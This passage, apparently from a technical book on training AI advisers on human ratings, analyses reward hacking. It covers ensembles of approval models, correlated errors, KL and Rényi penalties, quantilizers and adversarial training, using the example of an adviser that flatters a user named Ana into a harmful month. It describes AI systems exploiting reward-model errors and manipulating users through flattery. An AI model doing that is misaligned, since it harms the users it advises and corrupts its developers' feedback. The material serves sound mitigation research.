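None of these results shows that training on approval caused a lasting change in a real person. The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that some Claude users had adopted false beliefs, and that some of those users ended relationships or lost money as a result. The changes lasted at least until the conversation ended. But nobody compared these users with users of a Claude that had not been trained on approval, so we can't tell from these cases what the training contributed. Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the cause was the model, the users who chose to give feedback,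 or growing trust in AI.

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues assigned people at random, but it covered a single conversation with a chatbot that had not learned to flatter from ratings. A test of the reshaping plan would have to assign users at random to a version of the adviser from before or after training on approval, record their beliefs and values at the start, and ask about them again some months later without the adviser's involvement. Running this test with harmful advice would raise the ethical problems that led Williams and colleagues to simulate their users. Ordinary advice would be much easier to test, since companies already split their users between versions and would mainly need to add the later questions.

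## Averaging several approval models

If a search finds a plan by exploiting one approval model's mistakes, another model with different mistakes should give that plan an ordinary score. A developer can therefore train several approval models, called an ensemble, and trust a high score only when they agree. This does not protect against shared errors, which are mistakes that all the models make in the same direction.

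### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose an ensemble has k models and model i gives a plan the score R_i. The developer can combine the scores in three common ways:

- mean = (R_1 + … + R_k) / k
- worst case = the lowest of R_1, …, R_k
- penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

Here the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies the rules to three plans for Ana, with λ = 0.5. The padded plan repeats phrases that one model happens to overrate.

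| Plan | Five models' scores | Mean | Worst case | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.1, 3.3 | 3.20 | 3.0 | 3.19 |
| Padded | 9, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3.40 | 1.0 | −0.72 |
| Flattering | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 8.00 |

The mean ranks the padded plan above the honest one because a single very high score raises the padded plan's average. The other two rules reverse that order. All three rank the flattering plan first.

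The rules need scores on a common scale, but training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores. One model might therefore score every plan for Ana 100 points higher than the other models do. The mean would still rank the plans in the same order, but the worst-case rule would never use that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

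### Five models that differ only in their seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports the most favourable evidence for ensembles, from an experiment with a gold model. The researchers trained five approval models on the same 46,000 comparisons with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

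They then used best-of-n with up to 12,500 drafts, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With correct labels, none of the three rules led to overoptimization. With flipped labels, the mean led to overoptimization, but the worst case and the penalised mean did not. Compared with the average single model, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels.

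Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The worst-case and penalised rules reduced it but did not remove it until the researchers added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01), which did not noticeably reduce quality. A single approval model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered quality. Four and five models worked about equally well, and both did noticeably better than three.

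Running five models also takes five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) avoids this by training eight specialised parts inside one approval model and then merging them. In their tests, the merged model generally kept quality higher than four-model ensembles did, but quality still declined after its peak. All eight parts start as copies of the same network and learn from the same preferences, so merging offers little protection against an error they share.

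### Habits that every model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch, each on a different sample of the same text collection. They then trained each one on real people's choices five times, with a different seed each time, which gave them 25 approval models per task at each of three sizes.

The 25 models' accuracies on held-back ratings varied by only about a percentage point, but the models disagreed about summaries that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for an unselected summary. Models that shared its pretraining gave the same picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore came from one model's own errors.

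Ensembles recovered some of that loss, and varying the pretraining helped more than varying the final training. When a single model selected the summary, a larger approval model scored it above one from the original system 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models that had the same pretraining and to 90% with five that had different pretraining.

Some habits developed with every ensemble because all the models in the ensemble rewarded them. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the system's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of the replies that people had rated. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A system trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

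Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the models had not learned to favor them from the ratings. The models seem to have extrapolated in the same way to replies unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a model's decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. A month of daily flattery is much further from a typical rated reply than a list is.

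### Why the two experiments disagree

The gold-model experiment mostly tested ensembles on the kind of error they remove. Random label flips don't depend on the style of the answer, so the mistakes they cause probably differ from seed to seed. And because the gold model both produced the labels and scored the results, any bad habit it scored highly would have counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the answers and found that lists became more common. They also trained each system roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the approval models.

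This also explains why they found little difference between the rules. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on summaries. Penalizing disagreement can't help much when the models make the same mistake. Their more pessimistic result is the better guide for Ana's adviser, which would learn from human ratings.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

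Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit with a formula. Suppose an ensemble has J models, each with error variance σ², and the errors of two models have an average correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The error in the mean score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The σ²/J term in the variance shrinks as the developer adds models, but the other term, ρσ²(J − 1)/J, approaches ρσ². Averaging J models gives the same variance as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With J = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the variance is σ² × (0.2 + 0.64) = 0.84σ², which is equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent models. At that correlation, adding more models can never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.8 = 1.25.

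The next table applies this to the earlier search over a thousand drafts, in which a single model's error variance was 0.25.

| Ensemble | Worth in independent models | Error in the winner's score | Winner's intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 0.72 | 2.90 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 2.95 |
| Fifty models, ρ = 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.59 | 2.96 |
| Five models, ρ = 0 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 3.16 |

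The errors of real models are highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Using one model per developer did not help, and the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors tend to be more strongly correlated.

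In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic result. When a system is trained on the average of n approval models, the gap between its result and the one a perfect model would give shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the developer draws the models independently and that, over many draws, their scores for every answer would average out to the correct score. They leave systematic bias to future work. If raters tend to fall for flattery, the second assumption fails for the plan that Ana needs protection from.

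### What a search can still exploit

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from a best-of-n search. If v is the variance of the error in the mean score and the adviser compares K drafts, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v × ln K),

apart from a constant that affects all drafts equally and so can't change which one wins. The proof allows for the worst possibility, that the winner has the largest error of all K drafts. The winner's quality falls short of the best draft's by at most twice this amount on average.

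For the five correlated models in the table, v is 0.21, and the bound is 1.70 for a thousand drafts and 2.41 for a million. The actual error for a thousand drafts was 0.62, since the winning draft seldom has the largest error. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts, which makes large searches look fairly safe.

That reassurance holds only if large errors are about as rare as a bell curve of known width predicts. The one-in-a-million manipulative plan, with a score of 8 and an intended value of −10, has an error of 18. Such plans add only 18²/1,000,000, or about 0.0003, to the variance. A developer who estimated v from ordinary drafts would not notice them, yet if every model scored such a plan 8, one would win 63% of searches over a million drafts. Afrin and Shihab warn that an estimated variance can be severely optimistic when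 errors have heavy tails.

### A plan that all five models score 8

Suppose all five models learned from raters who fall for the same appeal. Each model scores Ana's flattering month at 8. The mean and the worst case are both 8, and the variance is zero, so the penalised mean is also 8 for any λ. The best honest plan among a thousand drafts scores about 3.6, so every rule selects the flattering month.

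Afrin and Shihab prove that no rule that uses only the scores can fix this. Each score is the plan's true quality plus that model's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The flattering month could be worth 8, with no errors, or −10, with an error of 18 in every model, and the five scores would be identical. Separating these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption about the errors.

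Disagreement among the models measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. The expected variance among their scores is σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which is 0.16σ² for five models with ρ = 0.8. The other 0.84σ² remains in the mean, where the adviser can't see it. If the errors were independent, the variance among the scores would be five times as large, but the mean would be far more accurate. A developer who chooses an ensemble for its low disagreement may therefore be choosing the one with the most shared error.

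Most cases will fall between these extremes. Suppose each model gives manipulative plans an average score of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example where a model detects some kinds of manipulation better than others. With a million drafts, the chance that a manipulative plan wins is roughly as follows.

| Ensemble | Mean rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 21% | 21% |
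| Five models, ρ = 0.8 | 21% | 12% |
| Five models, ρ = 0 | 13% | 1% |

Averaging five closely related approval models gives almost no protection against manipulative plans. The worst-case rule helps more because one low score is enough to reject a plan, but it also requires models whose errors are independent.

### When the models would disagree

The obvious way to get approval models that disagree is to train them on ratings from different people. A developer could train one model on ratings from recent graduates and another on ratings from careers counsellors who have watched clients drop their friends during a bad year at work. In Kohli's data, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine language models. But those annotators were judging sentences, and their mistakes had little to do with vanity. If nearly everyone likes hearing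 that they have outgrown their colleagues, models trained on different raters will mostly approve of the same flattery.

A different starting model can also help. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that approval models built on Meta's Llama initially favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion (connection with other people). More preference data reduced the difference, but one pair still differed a lot after more than 630,000 preferences. A model that favours connection might mark Ana's plan down for its advice about her friends, but only by luck, and the same model might overrate a plan that kept her in a bad job out of loyalty.

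Using ratings from different times is more promising when a plan changes the person. A model that predicts Ana's view on day one, after an honest description of the month, would probably score the flattering plan low. Suppose it scores the plan −5 and the other four models, which predict her view on day thirty, score it 8. The mean is 5.4, still well above the best honest plan's score. The worst case is −5 and the penalised mean is −8.1, so both cautious rules reject the plan. With λ = 0.05 instead of 0.5, the penalised mean would be about 4.0 and the flattering plan would be chosen again. But the worst-case rule also rejects any plan that would change Ana's mind for good reasons that she can't yet appreciate.

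Developers can also tell raters what a plan is likely to do. *RLHS* (2025) argues that when people rate a chatbot immediately, training can reward it for manipulating their predictions of how things will turn out. The paper proposes that a person acts on the advice, a model simulates the outcome, and the rater sees it before giving feedback. Ana's raters might read that after thirty days she had seen neither of her sceptical friends and had never worked out her savings. This helps only if the simulation covers the relevant side effects. If all five models learned from ratings based on the same simulator, anything it left out would lead to the same error in all of them.

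A model with better information should probably get more than a fifth of the weight. If the developer trusts the day-one model to recognise manipulation, it makes more sense to let that model veto plans than to average its score with those of four models that can't.

### Checking an ensemble against outside evidence

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows how a varied ensemble can fail and how little outside evidence may be needed to stabilize it. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, using as its reward the probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model was its own sole evaluator, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. The model had learned to repeat its answer and add empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion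 is that this is the correct answer".

Adding three evaluators from other model families and averaging all four verdicts made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the system had found phrases that worked on most of the evaluators. Using a single evaluator and showing it the true answer in 1% of its evaluations largely eliminated the collapse, and showing it the answer in 10% kept accuracy stable.

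There are no known correct scores for Ana's month, so a developer needs another measure of quality from outside the ensemble, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Any real anchor also has errors, and they look exactly like the fault the developer is trying to find, because when the anchor underrates a plan, all five models appear to overrate it together. In a simulation where the mean score's true error variance was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the anchor became noisier.

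Two anchors solve this if their errors are independent. The developer subtracts each anchor's score from the ensemble's mean score, multiplies the two differences for each plan, and averages the products over many plans. If all the errors average zero, the anchors' errors cancel out on average, which leaves the variance of the ensemble's error. In the simulation, this estimate stayed at about 0.62 however noisy the anchors were.

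The anchors' errors must be unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. Different names alone don't show that two language models have unrelated errors. If both anchors overrate flattery exactly as much as the ensemble does, both differences are zero and the ensemble looks perfect.

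For Ana, one anchor could be a calculation, from her bank and pension statements, of how long her savings would last. Another could be the judgment of a counsellor who interviewed her before the month began and has never read the adviser's messages. Neither covers everything that makes the month good or bad, but a flattering message is unlikely to distort both. Ana's own opinion six months later is a weaker anchor, because the month may have shaped it. A second counsellor who judges the plan from the same on-screen summary as the raters would probably share their mistakes.

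The choice of anchor also matters in experiments with real models. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained systems with a larger approval model that had learned from the same ratings as the ensemble, and with a separate language model that had not. They found more overoptimization with the separate model. Afrin and Shihab compared two approval models from different families as anchors. The two agreed moderately on mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but the correlation was −0.21 on open-ended requests, which are much closer to requests for advice about whether to leave a job.

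A thorough check also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to use their method to give a guarantee for real mathematics answers, but the guarantee they got from 80 pairs of drafts was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a tight one would need about 100,000 pairs. Even those 200,000 drafts would have only about an 18% chance of including a plan that occurs once in a million drafts. A developer should therefore also apply the anchors to the winners of large searches, where manipulative plans are most likely to appear.

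## Limiting the search

Developers who can't tell which of an approval model's high scores are wrong can still limit how hard a system searches for high-scoring plans. They can penalise the system for moving away from its original behaviour, stop the search early, or have the system pick at random among many plans that score well instead of taking the top one. Each limit sacrifices some quality. How much safer it makes the system depends on how large the approval model's errors can get and on how often the original behaviour was already manipulative.

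### Penalising distance

The system that does best under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each plan's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one plan scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4 (e²) when β = 1 and about 55 (e⁴) when β = 0.5.

Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, the average plan then has an intended value of 1/β and lies 0.625/β² nats from the start. Halving β doubles the value and quadruples the distance, so a looser penalty always helps Ana. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treating the proxy score as true value plus error. If the two are independent and light-tailed (roughly, extreme values are exponentially rare), and true value has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit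 as the penalty loosens.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x)

grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Bell curves and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed. If the proxy score has a heavy tail, Kwa and colleagues prove that some system reaches any average score you like at any KL divergence above zero, however small. The proof takes three steps.

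1. Pick a very high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c.
2. Each of those plans scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average score, however large t is.
3. The KL cost is about (c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(X > t)]. As t grows, c/t shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost falls to zero.

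The table shows the cost of adding at least 10 points to the average score when P(X > x) = 1/x³.

| Threshold t | Chance of scoring above t at the start | Chance afterwards | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

With an exponential tail, the same manoeuvre takes nearly 10 nats at every threshold. With a bell curve, it takes about 500 nats at a threshold of 100 and about 5,000 at 1,000.

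If true value is light-tailed, a system this close to its starting point can't be much better than it was at the start. In the last row, 999 people in 1,000 get an ordinary plan and one gets a plan with an absurd score. A reviewer who read 100 plans would have a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones.

The theorem shows that such systems exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which could allow real value to grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. Once a few extreme plans dominate the average score, the system gains most by making those plans more extreme, and it can stay within the limit by letting everything else get worse.

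### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one built on the small language model Pythia and a larger one named Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 replies from a chatbot. The scores looked close to a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. A system that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the chatbot's normal behaviour and gain less than 0.03 in average score.

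This is good evidence that the KL loophole was not available in these two models for short texts. It is weaker evidence about Ana's adviser, because the strings in the direct search were only 133 tokens long and no search can cover every possible string. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails are not enough for safety either, because the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example that breaks this condition. Value follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have a random error with variance 4, and all other plans have no error. The approval model is right on average at every level of quality, yet a hard enough search ends up among the mediocre plans, which are worth at most 1. Gao and colleagues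 found that a KL penalty works much like stopping early, but they still saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the fall, though they also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

Nobody seems to have measured whether errors about influence over people are heavy-tailed. Ana can't rate a month above 10, so a search against a model that predicts ratings on that scale can't find extreme scores. Scores learned from comparisons have no such ceiling. The tail also depends on how influence builds up. If each of thirty messages adds a little to Ana's approval, the total should be light-tailed. If each message multiplies the effect of the last, because growing trust makes her more receptive, the total looks more like a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

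A developer can remove the heavy tail by capping the score, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. They warn that this causes errors where extreme outcomes are real, since a stock-trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses. A cap also does nothing about a plan whose score is high but not absurd.

The one-in-a-million manipulative plan, with a score of 8 and a value of −10, is an example. The table compares a system that has found the best trade-off under a KL penalty with a best-of-n search at the same distance from the start.

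| β | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a manipulative plan | Best-of-n with the same divergence | Chance of a manipulative plan with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2% | 4 drafts | 0.0004% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 11 drafts | 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 10% | 36 drafts | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 42% | 2,000 drafts | 0.2% |

The two columns differ so much because KL divergence averages, over the system's output, the logarithm of how much likelier each plan has become. Making a one-in-a-million plan 100,000 times likelier brings it to only a tenth of the output and adds about 1.1 nats. Best-of-n can't do this, since it never makes any plan more than n times likelier. In practice reinforcement learning may miss the manipulative plan, because it can only reinforce plans it has drafted, but the same KL divergence still doesn't mean the same risk.

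### Capping how much likelier a plan can become

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability more heavily. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average factor by which the system has made its own plans more likely. Raising a plan's probability from one in a million to 10% gives a Rényi divergence of 9.2 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 1.1. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite for tails that fall off like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1, which are heavy but thinner than a power law. In their experiments, some of which used scores deliberately made heavy-tailed, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

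At infinite order, Rényi divergence depends only on the largest factor by which any plan's probability increases, so limiting the divergence caps that factor. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises, applies this cap directly. A quantilizer ranks the plans in a trusted distribution by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. It drops every plan below the cut-off and multiplies the probability of every plan above it by 1/q, so no class of plans becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from the trusted distribution, whatever the kind of harm.

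Suppose Ana's adviser drafts 10,000 plans and picks one of the top 100 at random, so that q is 1%. If one draft in a million is manipulative, her chance of getting a manipulative plan is at most 1 in 10,000, and almost exactly that in this example because manipulative plans outscore honest ones. Best-of-n over the same 10,000 drafts would give her a manipulative plan about 1% of the time. The bound depends on the base rate, as the next table shows. The middle row uses Anthropic's rate of severe potential for reality distortion as a rough guide.

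| Share of drafts that are manipulative | Bound at q = 10% | Bound at q = 1% | Bound at q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | None | None |
| *Average value of an honest plan* | *1.57* | *2.38* | *3.01* |

At a base rate of 1%, a quantilizer with q = 1% could give Ana a manipulative plan every time without breaking its guarantee. This is a concern with language models because they learn to write from human text, which contains plenty of sales pitches, guilt trips and flattery. A developer could instead use plans written by careers counsellors as the trusted distribution, but the adviser would then have to imitate the counsellors well.

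The developer also has to apply the cap to the whole month rather than to each message. Suppose the adviser chose each of thirty morning messages from the better-scoring half of its drafts. Each message could become twice as likely, so a particular sequence of thirty could become 2^30, or about a billion, times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

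Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three modified games, with recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its proxy reward by leaning forward, while the real aim was to travel and stay upright. Systems that maximised the proxy did badly at the real aim in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 1%, clearly beat simply imitating the recordings, and only in the hopping game. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The safety guarantee assumes that the recordings are acceptable on average and that the score doesn't undervalue good behaviour by more than a fixed amount.

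### When the trusted behaviour is an imitation

Developers can only penalise a system's distance from a model that imitates careful people, not from what those people would actually do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator has to give some probability, in unfamiliar situations, to many actions that the people would never take, especially simple ones. An optimiser can find those actions and make them common.

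They demonstrated this with a language model playing a teacher, which earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. They limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A separate language model judged the original teacher better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 88.7% with the 20-nat version. A 10-nat limit lets a model always show a behaviour that the original would show in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations.

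Most of the divergence came when the teacher first switched to silence, and staying silent added almost none. Under the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as common in longer conversations. If an adviser could likewise diverge once to adopt a flattering tone and then keep it up for a month with almost no further divergence, the developer could learn very little from a small average divergence per message. The researchers recommend considering the total divergence. They also prove, for an idealised imitator, that the safe limit on this total grows extremely slowly as the imitator sees more human behaviour.

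Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person it imitates would give. Where those models disagree, the imitator asks a human for help. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build one, and Cohen and colleagues expect that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance.

### Two defences from 2026

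Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the score has a correlation of r with true value across the plans a system starts with. Many possible measures of value fit that description, and they differ wildly on plans the starting system rarely produces. The researchers train the system to do as well as possible under whichever of these measures is worst for it. They show that this amounts to maximising

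r × S − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − S²),

where S is the average score, measured in standard deviations above the starting average. The term χ² is the average factor by which the system has made its own plans likelier, minus 1. The formula gives the guaranteed improvement in true value, also in standard deviations.

In the bell-curve model for Ana, r is about 0.89. Applying the formula to best-of-n gives these guarantees.

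| Drafts compared | Actual improvement if the bell curves hold | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 1.85 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.24 | −0.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | −6.99 |

The guarantee peaks at about eight drafts, although in this model the real quality keeps rising with more drafts. They differ because the guarantee has to hold for every error consistent with the correlation.

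Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and on training a language model. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalises distance, and its true results remained competitive. The worst-case advantage is partly expected, since the method maximises the worst case. The best settings for r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and the researchers say there is no principled way to choose it. They also offer a version that assumes value is a weighted sum of known features, which avoids some needless caution but loses its advantage when the features are wrong.

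Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead check the direction of each training update. For each request, training draws a group of answers, makes those that score above the group average more likely and makes the others less likely. An error in the score does the most direct harm when it puts a poor answer on the wrong side of the average. The researchers therefore calculate how far the weights in the approval model's last layer would have to change to move an answer across it:

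margin = |score − group average| / distance of the answer's internal features from the group's average features.

One method multiplies each update by 1 − ε/margin, where ε is a threshold reset for each batch. Updates with a large margin hardly change, those with a margin closer to ε shrink, and those with a margin below ε reverse direction.

A gold model preferred a 1-billion-parameter system's summaries to human-written ones 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% after training with the sign check. The gain over ordinary training was smaller or absent for other systems. For one 1.5-billion-parameter system, the rate was 66.0% with the check, 66.9% with ordinary training and 78.3% with a rival method. For a 3-billion-parameter system, it was 91.2% with the check and 89.9% with ordinary training. For the 1-billion-parameter system, the check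 also beat ordinary training stopped at its best point. But quality still collapsed when the KL penalty was very small, so the check doesn't replace the penalty.

The check would probably not stop Ana's flattering month. If that plan scores 8 in a group that averages 1, its margin is small only if its internal features are very unusual. The positive sign may even predict her approval correctly, and is wrong only about the plan's value to her.

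### Choosing the limit

A developer can set a quantilizer's q by dividing the base rate of manipulative drafts by the rate the developer will tolerate. If one draft in a million is manipulative and the developer accepts one manipulative plan per 10,000 users, q is 1%. At the tolerated rate, a service with a million users would send out about 100 manipulative plans, compared with one if it never searched.

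Another approach is to maximise the average outcome. The next table keeps the bell-curve assumptions and a value of −10 for a manipulative plan.

| Share of drafts that are manipulative | Best q | Average value at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0.006% | 3.4 |
| 1 in 1,300 | About 3% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | About 23% | 0.7 |

The best limit varies by a factor of several thousand depending on the base rate of manipulative drafts, so a developer who guesses that rate badly will choose a bad limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, someone would have to check about three million drafts, find no manipulation, and be able to recognise it if it were there.

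Several methods aim to set the limit from data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for finding the search strength at which quality peaks, and reports that hedging clearly beat ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models how densely the scores cluster near the maximum for each request, so that the search can be adjusted for each one. That could help if some requests produce many more overrated plans than others. As with an ensemble, a developer would still need an outside measure of quality.

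Softer selection has also had mixed results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots, where increasing the number of candidates made selection favour actions with over-optimistic scores. It also tests drawing one of 75 candidates with probabilities that depend on their scores. This brought a modest improvement, but no single degree of softness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

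*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how a quantilizer could adjust its threshold as it learns. A comment reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. Drawing many drafts and sampling from the top fraction q of them avoids training, but is slow when q is tiny.

### What caution costs

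A cap that makes manipulative plans rare also makes good unusual plans rare. Suppose the best plan for Ana is to swap jobs for a month with someone at a partner firm, and the adviser drafts it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 1% would suggest it at most once in 10,000 times. More search is valuable precisely when few people would think of the best plan.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of loss in small simulated worlds with randomly generated pairs of proxy and true rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. In most of the experiments there was no fall to avoid, so stopping early had no benefit. Giving up more reward may be justified in Ana's case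 than in a simulated maze, because a manipulative plan can leave her worse off than having no adviser.

Commercial competition makes it harder for a company to accept the worse honest plans that come with a limited search. If one company compares 100 drafts and its rival compares a million, the rival's honest plans are better (4.35 against 2.24 in the bell-curve model). The rival's manipulative plans also get excellent ratings, so comparing ratings would favour it for both reasons. A company that limits its search can show its advantage only with other evidence, such as how customers are doing six months later. Few customers would wait that long, and a company acting alone could lose them first.

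MIRI describes an idea of Taylor's that might reduce the disadvantage. A system could search hard within a restricted domain where its choices have little impact, and keep to the cautious rule elsewhere. Ana's adviser could search hundreds of thousands of job advertisements, and millions of combinations of savings, pension and insurance options, where the answer can be checked by calculation. It would use a much stricter limit for the morning messages and for any advice about whom she should see. The boundary is hard to draw, because a selection of job advertisements can also flatter her.

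## Training the model on its own failures

Limits on search leave the approval model's errors in place, whereas adversarial training tries to remove them. Developers run a loop:

1. Search for outputs that score highly but are bad.
2. Label them as bad, usually by pairing each one with a better output for the same request.
3. Add the pairs to the training data and retrain the approval model.
4. Search again, and stop when the search no longer finds anything.

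Unlike retraining on ratings of a system's latest answers, this method has developers look for failures on purpose. Step 2 is trivial for altered photographs but is the hardest step for Ana's plans.

### Answers that one model likes and another dislikes

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, a method that trains an approval model on its own failures without asking people for labels. It needs a second approval model to compare with the one under test. The researchers trained a separate language model to write answers that the tested model scores above average for the request and the second model scores very low. When they gave the two scores equal weight, the success rate in a test with a gold model fell from 93% to 16%.

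The researchers ran this search against three reward models that did well on a public benchmark, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged the answer that the reward model preferred to be worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. When the researchers instead trained a chatbot for too long against the same reward models, the figures were 18 to 24%.

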